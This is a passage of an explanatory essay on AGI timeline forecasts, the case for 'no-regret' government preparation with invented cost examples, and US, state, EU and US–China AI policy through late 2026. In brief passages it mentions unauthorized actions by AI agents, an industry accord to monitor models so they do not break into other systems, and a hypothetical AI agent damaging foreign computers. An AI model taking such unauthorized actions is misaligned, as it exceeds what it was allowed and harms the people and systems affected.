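METR's report on Anthropic led several well-known forecasters to shorten their timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for strong AGI had been 2030 a year earlier, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine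 called such near-term fears an outlier even among people who worry about AI taking over.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought some of them were overreacting. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, which he noted was lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. But he would be surprised if nothing close to full automation existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development down.

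Larger groups either expect AGI much later or use the term to mean something else. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines predictions from anyone who submits one.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | When forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI speeds up its own development explosively | 2027 | November 2026 |
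| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | Spring 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | Spring 2026 |

Different definitions account for much of this spread. The institute asked about AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay its date by decades. Metaculus's harder question includes a robot that can assemble a model car, which is not a cognitive task in the sense Klein's informants meant. Kokotajlo's event concerns AI research, which an AI system could automate while still being bad at legal work. Klein's definition is stricter than Metaculus's easier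 question and, apart from the robot, probably about as strict as the harder one.

The institute's survey and the Metaculus figures predate both Astra and METR's report. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

On the other hand, the recent shift toward 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks from the number of people involved, because they were mostly reacting to one heavily redacted report. They also know one another well. The AI Futures Project works one floor above METR, and Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who has issued a similar warning. Kokotajlo's date moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. It is right to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a date that moves by years within twelve months doesn't justify much confidence in the exact year.

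In March 2025 it was reasonable to think AGI might arrive within Klein's two to three years, and Marcus's "almost zero chance" was too low. But Klein was wrong to present it as the likely outcome. He had no evidence then that progress in mathematics and code would spread to everything else, and it has spread only unevenly since.

### What to look for by March 2028

Another executive announcing AGI would settle nothing, and neither would another perfect score on a test. These results would tell readers more:

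- **OpenAI's real tasks.** The forecast would look good if agents completed nine in ten of the 4–8 hour tasks without help, including the kinds at which they now fail three times out of four. If the figure is still around 50 or 60 percent, Klein was too early.
- **Who has the ideas.** OpenAI's researchers currently credit people with most of the important ideas in its models. It would be a major change if they began to credit the models.
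- **Judgment.** METR's staff could find AI-designed tests good enough to use, and models could match people at assessing arguments that have no agreed answer.
- **An ordinary office job.** An employer could give an AI system the instructions, accounts and colleagues that a new employee gets, leave it in the job for six months, and supervise it no more closely than a person. Klein's definition requires this to work in most occupations, and not just in software companies.

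If METR's time horizon reaches several months by then but the items on this list have barely changed, that would be strong evidence for Marcus's view that success on tests doesn't carry over to general ability.

A deliberate slowdown would make the result harder to interpret. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, and OpenAI has already dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. If AGI comes late because companies held their models back, Klein's date will be wrong for a different reason than those Marcus gave.

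## Whether governments should prepare for something uncertain

At the end of 2026, forecasts for AGI ranged from 2027 to 2050, and governments couldn't wait for the forecasters to agree. Roose had argued in March 2025 that institutions should start preparing at once, even if AGI didn't arrive until 2036, ten years later than he expected, because most of the advice he had heard amounted to "things we should be doing anyway".

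His column, as the Oman Observer ran it, gives six examples:

- modernize energy infrastructure
- strengthen cybersecurity
- speed up the approval of drugs that AI has designed
- write rules to prevent the most serious harms from AI
- teach AI literacy in schools
- put children's social and emotional development ahead of technical skills that will soon be obsolete

A no-regret measure is a policy worth adopting whether or not AGI arrives soon. Roose thought all six qualified.

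### The case for overpreparing

Roose made his argument under the subheading "Overpreparing Is Best". It has roughly these steps:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years, and nobody can rule that out.
2. The measures would be worth taking even if it arrived much later.
3. Preparing too much therefore does little harm.
4. Preparing too late could do great harm, and it may be impossible to catch up.
5. So governments should start now.

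This argument doesn't need a date for AGI, so someone who agreed with Marcus about the timing could still accept it.

The third step is the weakest. Roose said *most* of the advice was sensible anyway, but the rest could include the most expensive measures. His list leaves out chip controls, public money for data centers, and limits on what labs may build.

Even things that governments should be doing anyway can be hard to do. Klein's book *Abundance*, written with Derek Thompson, is largely about this problem. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), Klein contrasted the 23,000 miles of high-speed rail that China had built with California's failure to build 500. The objection to his program that troubled him most was about how much say the public would have. A government can build faster if residents have fewer chances to sue or to speak at planning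 meetings, but then it can also ignore people whom a project would harm. Modernizing the grid involves the same tradeoff when it requires new power lines, even if nearly everyone agrees it needs doing.

Some technology executives feared that premature alarm about AGI would lead to heavy regulation. Roose thought this unlikely, because the Trump administration wanted to speed AI up and the companies were spending too much to slow down voluntarily. His prediction about Washington was reasonable, but it doesn't address how much damage an excessive rule would do if a state or a later administration adopted one.

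He also didn't worry about individuals overpreparing, though they can do so by giving up something valuable because they expect AGI soon. Maxwell Tabarrok, who was going to Harvard for a doctorate in economics, argued that the skills should still be broadly useful and that most other careers were just as uncertain. Zvi, in *AI #107*, thought Tabarrok should be warier but agreed that the choice made sense for him. Someone who turned down the same offer because they expected AGI in 2027 would have needlessly given up years of training if it came in 2036.

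### A worked example

Suppose AGI will arrive in either 2028 or 2036, and a government is considering two measures. All the numbers here are invented, are in billions of dollars, and leave out any government spending in the 2030s.

One measure, securing hospital computers, costs 10. Without it, ordinary criminals will do 12 worth of damage by 2036. If AGI arrives in 2028, attackers who use it will do another 100. If it arrives in 2036, the government will have time to secure the hospitals first.

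The other is to build data centers, which costs 60. Their chips will be obsolete well before 2036. If AGI arrives in 2028, a country without the data centers will lose 100 by falling behind its rivals. If it arrives in 2036, the country will lose nothing by waiting.

| Choice in 2025 | Total cost if AGI arrives in 2028 | Total cost if AGI arrives in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the hospitals | 10 | 10 |
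| Leave the hospitals as they are | 112 | 12 |
| Build the data centers | 60 | 60 |
| Build no data centers | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare the sites, and build later only if AGI looks close | 60 | 10 |

Securing the hospitals is cheaper in both columns, so the government doesn't need to estimate when AGI will arrive. Roose's argument works perfectly here.

The data centers are different. If the chance of AGI in 2028 is *p*, building nothing costs 100 × *p* on average, so building everything now is cheaper only if *p* is above 60 percent. More generally, a government should act now when

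*p* × *L* > *C* − *B*

where *L* is the extra loss that the measure prevents if AGI comes early, *C* is what the measure costs, and *B* is the benefit it brings in either case. For the hospitals, *C* − *B* is 10 − 12, which is negative, so the condition holds for any *p*. For the data centers it is 60, and the government is back to arguing about timelines.

In the last row, the government spends 10 now on land, permits and grid connections, and the other 50 only if AGI looks close. With a 30 percent chance of AGI in 2028, this costs 25 on average, compared with 30 for building nothing and 60 for building everything. This plan is cheaper than building nothing whenever *p* is above 20 percent.

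But this approach needs a clear warning early enough to act on. Roose doubted that most people would get one, fearing they would notice powerful AI only when it took their job or caught them in a scam. Specialists may do better, but Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later and then earlier again within about a year, so a government that followed the forecasts closely could easily start and stop building at the wrong times.

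### Sorting Roose's list

Cybersecurity is the clearest no-regret measure of the six. Criminals already attack hospitals and schools, and better defenses would help whether or not the next attackers use AI.

Modernizing the grid would also be useful without AGI, because homes and factories need reliable electricity. But they may not need a large new power plant beside a data center that closes after five years, so the case for a particular project depends on who else would use the power.

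Klein told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected AI to produce many more promising drug molecules within five to ten years, partly through specialized systems such as AlphaFold that aren't AGI. He wanted the government to prepare the rest of the drug development process to handle them, because researchers already struggle to find enough animals and human volunteers for tests. People working on a vaccine against all coronaviruses had told him that they spent much of their time looking for monkeys.

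Testing capacity can limit how many new drugs AI brings to patients. In an invented example, researchers can test 100 drug candidates a year, and 10 of them work. AI then supplies 300 candidates a year, of which one in five would work. Patients get 20 new drugs a year if researchers can still test only 100 candidates, and 60 if they can test all 300.

Roose's phrase "speeding up the approval pipeline" covers both adding testing capacity and approving drugs on weaker evidence. More testing capacity would be useful even if AI progress stopped, because it would also help with drugs that people design. Approving drugs on weaker evidence, however, could put a harmful drug on the market.

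"Regulations to prevent the most serious AI harms" is broader still, and could mean anything from a report that takes a company a day to prepare to a license required to train a large model. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI killing everyone far more than Roose does in his column, thought the measures that would help prevent it would "cost very little" in capability or productivity. In the same passage, he complained that America was instead putting up barriers to useful applications of AI. His estimate assumes that governments act wisely, so it supports only a short list of well-designed rules.

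Roose lists two proposals for schools, but only one depends on his forecast that AGI is close. Teaching AI literacy costs little and is useful now, though teachers will have to keep updating the lessons. Social and emotional development is also worth teaching anyway, but Roose's reason for putting it *ahead* of technical skills, that they are "soon-to-be-obsolete," assumes his forecast is right. A child who started first grade in 2025 will finish high school in 2037. If AGI arrives in 2036, this child's older brothers and sisters may have worked for years in jobs that required the skills their schools stopped teaching.

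At least four of the six are therefore mostly safe, if governments choose sensible versions of them. The AI Now Institute had complained that the race for AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore the AI systems people already live with. Better cybersecurity and AI literacy are a fair answer to that complaint, since both would help with today's scams.

### The bets Marcus objected to

The policies that Klein and Buchanan discussed were more expensive. Marcus singled out the export controls and the huge investment in infrastructure, which he said would also considerably harm the environment. In his view, these policies assumed both that AGI was near and that language models would lead to it. If language models were the wrong path, the country might be "massively wasting resources" and fighting over the wrong technology.

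If AGI does arrive by 2028, it will almost certainly come from language models or systems built around them, because no other method is far enough along. Marcus's second assumption therefore adds little risk for someone who already accepts the first. If the two were unrelated and each had an even chance, both would hold only a quarter of the time. Marcus's doubt about the date matters more, because the data centers in the example lose money at any chance below 60 percent.

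Marcus's objection is weaker against export controls, which officials also justified for reasons unrelated to AGI. It is fairly strong against infrastructure, but the risk to the public depends on who pays. Private investors backed Stargate, the $500 billion plan, so they will bear much of the loss if it fails. Taxpayers and electricity customers are more exposed when a government subsidizes construction or a utility expands the grid for a customer that later leaves. Some of the equipment would also be useful to researchers building the hybrid systems Marcus prefers, since those systems need chips for their neural networks.

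Marcus proposed funding other kinds of AI research. The day after Klein's episode came out, he wrote that he had just read about a Chinese group's "potentially important" work on neurosymbolic AI, the hybrid approach he has long favored. He feared that America's commitment to language models, together with the cuts to its scientific institutions, could "ultimately lead to its undoing".

The proposed research into other methods is useful if language models stall and a country needs something else in the 2030s. Roose's measures, which include no research, limit the damage if AGI comes early and institutions are unready. The research is also cheap compared with Stargate, since 1 percent of the sum promised for that project would be $5 billion. A government that is really unsure about AGI should want both the research and Roose's measures.

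### "A little hazy"

Klein was more troubled than Roose by the question of how to respond. Near the end of the interview, he complained to Buchanan that people could describe the technology, but that things got "a little hazy" when it came to what to do about it.

Klein pointed out how little the Biden administration had done to restrain the technology. As he summarized Buchanan's account, everything was voluntary, and officials had asked companies only to share safety data. Yet the investor Marc Andreessen and other "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, had attacked the administration fiercely. Klein wondered whether the two sides differed on anything besides tone. He asked Buchanan whether people weren't thinking creatively enough or it just wasn't time to act, and told him to reconcile the calm of their conversation with its starting point.

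Buchanan answered that officials could see the trend without a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, because they have to understand what a policy does before adopting it. He made an exception for chip controls, which he called "robustly good" and worth doing early because they would buy time. He said the next team would have to decide how much to regulate. In a closing remark that Marcus admired, Buchanan said he could see which decisions were coming without claiming to "know with certainty what the answer is going to be in 2027".

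Buchanan's position is logically consistent. A doctor can be sure an epidemic is coming without knowing which drug will work, but can still count the beds and decide who gets them first. Similarly, a government could decide in advance which test results would lead it to ask a lab to delay a model, and which official would ask. This planning takes some staff time and doesn't require committing to a particular forecast. Buchanan's answer justifies leaving the details of 2027 open, but it doesn't explain why the administration had so little planning of this kind to describe.

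His approach also depended on successors who wanted to finish the work. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* noted that administrations normally pass on a lot of institutional knowledge, but that the new one had decided to break with the previous one as much as it could.

Ten days after the interview, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who used to work for Klein, took up the same problem in an Understanding AI article headlined "Nobody knows what to do about AGI". Lee observed that lots of people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that would mean. Roose's column, published the same day, made six suggestions that are one possible answer.

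Taken literally, Lee's headline is too strong, because plenty of people had ideas. The period for public comments on America's AI strategy had just closed, and in *AI #108* Zvi planned to review proposals from Google, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. California had also released a draft report on the risks of frontier models, which Zvi was surprised to find good. But Washington had more proposals than it could combine, and there was no agreement on what they were supposed to achieve. Google sells AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop its development, so they will not agree on what preparing means.

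### Layoffs first, or a working system first

On 7 March, three days after the Buchanan episode, Cowen turned Klein's own question on him and asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI. Cowen offered an answer himself: "We should just lay off people, right?" He soon qualified this, saying that layoffs were only an early step and that agencies could move staff to wherever AI created more work.

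Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was then firing federal employees, and some people argued that the firings were preparation for AGI. Cowen guessed that perhaps a fifth of those involved saw them that way. He thought that much of the government could be run by far fewer people, who would direct AI systems. He gave the example of Midjourney, the maker of an image generator, which had only eight employees when it was at its most innovative. He also imagined an American foreign aid agency that used AGI and about 350 employees to give away more money than before.

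Klein replied that a government first has to decide what it wants the AI to do. He could accept a much smaller aid agency, but thought most of the improvement would come from a coherent idea of what the aid was for, which officials could work out without AGI. People would still have to give vaccinations. In other agencies, AI might at first create more work, for example if it produced more drugs than regulators could handle.

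Cowen and Klein disagreed most sharply about whether the firings should come first. Cowen thought reform had to begin with "the chainsaws" because federal employees were so hard to remove. In his view, later administrations could rehire whoever they needed and correct the mistakes over 8 to 12 years, much as the New Deal agencies had started badly and improved. Klein wanted "to see the thing we are doing the firings for working first", and he doubted that a company of three people was a good model for the Social Security Administration in 2027.

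Klein's order is better if firing is hard to undo, and he gave some evidence that it is. Agencies had spent a long time recruiting certain specialists, who needed exemptions from the normal pay rules. Officials had dismissed people who worked on nuclear safety, then scrambled to rehire them. He also knew people at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who had recovered money for victims of scams, and he expected AI to make scams more common. If a government fires such people in 2025 for the sake of a system that arrives in 2036, it loses eleven years of their work.

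Klein expected AGI within about three years but still wanted to wait before making cuts because of it. He did support one change that would be useful whether or not AGI arrived, and that would fit well on Roose's list. He said on Conversations with Tyler that civil service rules made it much too difficult to hire, fire and reorganize. Looser rules would let agencies respond to AI once they saw what it did, and also fill ordinary vacancies faster.

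### Too mild for the stated danger

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that a government that really knew AGI was coming would conclude that it had to nationalize or ban the technology before the labs overthrew or killed everyone, rather than wonder whether to act at all. The commenter wrote that the companies were "already literally saying they're going to build God", and concluded that the government clearly hadn't understood them.

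This commenter was very skeptical that AGI was near. But they thought it unreasonable to put the chance of superintelligence by 2028 below 10 percent, and considered 10 percent "risk enough" for decisive action.

The reasoning is the same as in the worked example, but the loss is much larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028, a 20 percent chance that it would be catastrophic, and a 20 percent chance that a ban would prevent the catastrophe. The ban would then have a 0.4 percent chance, or 1 in 250, of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that chance is enough to justify a very expensive ban.

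Roose's list looks inadequate to anyone who takes the worst outcomes seriously, because better cybersecurity and AI literacy would do little against a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control. Clark observed in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they believe badly managed AI could literally end the world. When they and Roose talk about "preparing for AGI", they can mean programs that have almost nothing in common.

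But the calculation is only as reliable as its last number, the chance that the measure works. It also has to include the dangers that the measure creates. Nationalizing the labs would put the most powerful AI under the control of one government, and Buchanan had warned Klein that unchecked use of AI could encroach fundamentally on people's rights. If nationalization raised the chance of an equally bad outcome by more than 0.4 percentage points, it would do more harm than good. The commenter also suggested nationalization or a ban as if either would be enough, although nationalization would continue the work under government control and a ban would end it. Choosing between them would require the kind of understanding that Buchanan said had to come before action.

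Other readers disagreed about what governments can manage. One wrote that American officials had often mishandled problems despite good intentions and then left the mistakes in place for decades. Another replied that governments do solve such problems, but very slowly. If governments are slow to act, they have reason to start early, but also to avoid commitments that are hard to undo if they are slow to correct mistakes. Legislators could partly meet both concerns by soon passing a rule that expires after three years unless they vote to renew it.

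## How prepared governments were, and what they did next

Roose's statement that there was no realistic plan "at any level of government" could mean that officials didn't know what was coming, that they knew but had no legal power to act, or that they had the power but hadn't decided how to use it. The evidence differs for each possibility.

### What existed in March 2025

Governments had already done a fair amount about advanced AI, but very little of it could make an AI company do anything.

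| Measure | What it could compel in March 2025 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order of October 2023 | Nothing | Trump revoked it in January 2025. Until then, developers of the largest models had to report their safety tests |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | Action by military and intelligence agencies | Companies took part only if they wanted to |
| US and UK AI safety institutes | Nothing | Labs chose whether to let them test a model |
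| US chip controls | Sellers needed a license to export advanced chips to China | They didn't cover what American labs did with their own chips |
| EU AI Act | An end to a few uses of AI, such as social scoring | Duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and enforcement a year later |

The chip controls were the only American measure with much force. If a San Francisco lab had finished a dangerous model that month, no federal AI safety rule would have stopped its release. Scientists at the two institutes could have tested the model first, but the lab could have refused the tests or ignored the results.

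This weakness was partly a choice, because the Trump administration could have tried to keep collecting the reports that Biden's order required. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defense. Critics doubted that the law covered AI safety tests, but it was still in force when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

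Roose's phrase fits the EU least well. The EU had passed a law that gave makers of the most capable models specific duties, each with a start date. But the law mainly regulates products. It exempts military AI and does very little for people who lose their jobs to AI.

### Officials who knew

The charge that governments were ignorant about AI is the easiest to reject, at least for senior officials. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI expertise. He also said the October 2024 memorandum gave the intelligence agencies "a lot of top cover and direction" for adopting AI.

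Biden signed that memorandum about three months before he left office. "And then we were all out by January," said Buchanan, its main author, adding that he didn't know its current status. He also worried that the intelligence agencies had since lost some of the people who understood AI best. If he couldn't tell whether anyone was still carrying out the policy, the knowledge behind it probably belonged to a few officials more than to the government.

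The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) uses electricity as its example. It argues that a small team could have predicted the AI boom's demand for power years ahead by extending the trend in computing power, but that the government "lacked the staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to do so. The brief predictably blames much of this on earlier administrations. It is more persuasive when it admits that, fourteen months into Trump's term, the federal government was still "not fully prepared".

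Pay is one reason. Most federal employees can't earn more than $195,200 a year, while Mahmood puts the median software engineer at the leading AI companies above $500,000. Experts who join the government may also have to sell their shares in technology companies. In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which recruits groups of 1,000 technologists for one or two years. In the first month 35,000 people expressed interest, which suggests many would serve for a while despite the pay. It is less clear whether recruits who leave after a year or two can give agencies the institutional memory they have lacked.

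### A plan with no "shalls"

President Trump ordered an AI plan in the first week of his second term, and the White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Dean Ball, who drafted most of it, described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* after he left government.

The plan has more than 90 recommendations, each of which federal agencies could carry out with the money and legal authority they already had. The plan is realistic in a sense Roose might have accepted, because agencies didn't have to wait for Congress, but it leaves out anything that needs a new law or a large budget.

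Agencies also did not have to obey it. Ball called it a "should" document with "no 'shalls'", and the office he worked in controls no budget. He had to persuade each agency, often by visiting in person. He thought deadlines and presidential events worked better than instructions, because an agency will usually finish a project if the president is coming to open it.

Much of the plan was about getting ahead in AI and using it. For example, intelligence agencies would track what Chinese labs could do, and the Pentagon would get a proving ground for drones and other autonomous vehicles. These are sensible preparations for a world in which AI keeps improving, but the plan did little to address Klein's question of what a government should do when a system can replace most office workers, or when one lab has such a system and its rivals don't.

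Ball told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff could look only about ten days ahead, and that some passages in the plan were vague because the ideas needed more discussion than he could fit into three months. He concluded that the White House was a bad place to develop new ideas, and that people had to arrive with them "fully baked". If Ball is right, Buchanan left the harder decisions to successors who were unlikely to have time to work them out.

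In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. Labs still decided whether to work with it. Congress had never passed a law establishing it, according to Mahmood, who also considered it underfunded. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can shrink or close the office, even though it is supposed to tell the government how dangerous new models are.

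### Washington against the states

With no federal law on AI safety, state legislatures wrote their own, and Washington repeatedly tried to stop them. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

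The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed in July with a draft statement that federal rules override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) observes that none of these measures was a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to cancel a state's law. Courts haven't settled the matter, but pressure can work without a ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. (The state's governor had also had doubts about the old law from the start.)

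California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws apply to developers of the largest models and rely mainly on disclosure. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
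| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

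The fines differ greatly in size. California's maximum is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in every 26 minutes and would hardly notice. A fine of three percent of that revenue would be $600 million, or about eleven days' worth. The state laws probably depend more on embarrassment, since journalists, investors and plaintiffs' lawyers can use a lab's broken published promises against it.

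Neither state can stop a lab from releasing a model just because officials think it's dangerous. The European Commission came closer in August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it, with a fine for refusing. These powers cover only the European market, so a lab could keep a model out of Europe and still use it in California to develop the next one. People who expect AI to speed up its own progress worry most about that use.

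### What Congress might add

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would close this gap. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly the threshold in the state laws, and would require incident reports and independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could also issue an "emergency order" to suspend a model's development, release or *internal use* if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

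The bill's first sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have since disagreed over whether states could add their own rules. The original version would have barred them from doing so on audits, transparency and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cited a report that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes.

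Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Other bills go much further than Trahan's. One, by Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists to oversee it. Nate Silver had criticized Sanders in January 2025 for saying almost nothing about AI. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and on 2 December Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without a comprehensive federal law.

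The charge that governments lacked legal power was therefore largely true of the US federal government in March 2025 and remained so at the end of 2026. It had become much less true of the EU and somewhat less true of California. A law may also be out of date soon after it passes. At the panel Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The same problem affects Congress, which went more than three years without agreeing on AI legislation.

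### The accord of September 2026

Unauthorized actions by AI agents changed the politics of AI in Washington in 2026. Trump had already ordered officials in June to set up a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release. On 29 September, he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is less significant than it sounds, because Trump had told federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

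The accord is one page long. As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarizes it, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring during training and use, so that models don't break into other systems or help with biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an outside auditor who checks it independently
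- a committee of the company's board that reads the audits and makes sure someone fixes the problems

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, said the same day that how to deal with the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

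Public companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and that system works tolerably well. But financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply and a regulator that can punish them for careless work, and AI auditors under the accord don't have either yet. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls a month after that, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who starts promptly will therefore have to begin without those standards.

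Still, these are the first dates by which the administration expects the companies to do anything specific about safety. According to Ball, deadlines are what get things done in government. Outsiders will be able to see in February whether the companies met these deadlines.

The administration's new task force should also report in February. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days. Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat" and has said that companies are responsible for what their products do. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he is considering mandatory incident reports. Meanwhile, the government is trying out its existing powers. The FTC, which can compel testimony and documents, is investigating several AI companies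 for unfair or deceptive practices, and the Justice Department has formed a task force to coordinate its AI cases.

A requirement to report incidents would restore something like the flow of information that Biden's order provided and Trump ended. It would probably be more useful than the original, because officials would learn about things that had gone wrong as well as test results.

### Chips and the channel to Beijing

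The Biden administration's chip controls were the strongest tool Trump inherited, and he has used them inconsistently. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, his administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an advanced AI chip. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Some were for Tencent and Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

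In November 2026 the department reversed course and issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centers outside China. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip limits to the annual defense bill. Enforcement is a longer-standing problem. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a serious objection to his policy was that the government couldn't carry it out because the bureau responsible is chronically underfunded. He didn't accept that conclusion, but he wished he had strengthened enforcement.

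Talks with China have made more progress than the columnists might have expected. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) summarizes a November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel was still being set up and that the countries meant to share what they had learned about testing new models before release.

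Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported "no major breakthrough". Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't act alone in major military operations. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that AI should remain under human control. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. On the Shenzhen trip, Trump also told other Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

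An incident channel between the US and China would be most useful if an AI agent from one country damaged computers in the other. The victim would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack, and a prompt warning could prevent a wrong guess. But the US government can only warn China about incidents it has heard of, and no federal law requires labs to report them. California's SB 53 does require labs there to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so state officials could know about a dangerous accident before the federal officials responsible for warning China.

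### Nobody's plan for lost jobs

The record shows the least preparation for job losses. Biden's 2023 order asked for reports on how AI might affect workers and how agencies could help people it displaced. The Action Plan told the Labor Department to study the subject and to pay for some retraining out of existing funds. Neither document said what the government would do if several million office workers lost their jobs in a couple of years.

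In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund, which would use revenue connected with the depreciation of AI data centers to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. He and Senator Mike Rounds also want an Economy of the Future Commission to look for ways Congress could support workers. Crowell & Moring listed both proposals among the ideas awaiting the new Congress, and neither had become law.

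For now, displaced workers have ordinary unemployment insurance. Most states pay it for up to 26 weeks, and it can last longer where unemployment is high. It was designed for recessions, when many people eventually return to the same kind of work. Half a year is very little time for a 45-year-old accountant to learn another occupation, especially if AI may soon be able to do that job too.

The automatic extension is still a good model. Legislators wrote it without knowing when the next recession would come, and it takes effect when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Congress could write a similar rule for AI that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. For example, longer benefits and paid retraining might begin if employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 10 percent in a year while the rest of the economy was growing. The benefits would cost nothing if that never happened.

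Governments could also reasonably wait to pay for a large program, because mass layoffs haven't come. The effects on employment by late 2026 were small outside the youngest workers, so the program might have spent money on a problem that barely existed, though writing the rule would still be worthwhile.

### If a lab called tomorrow

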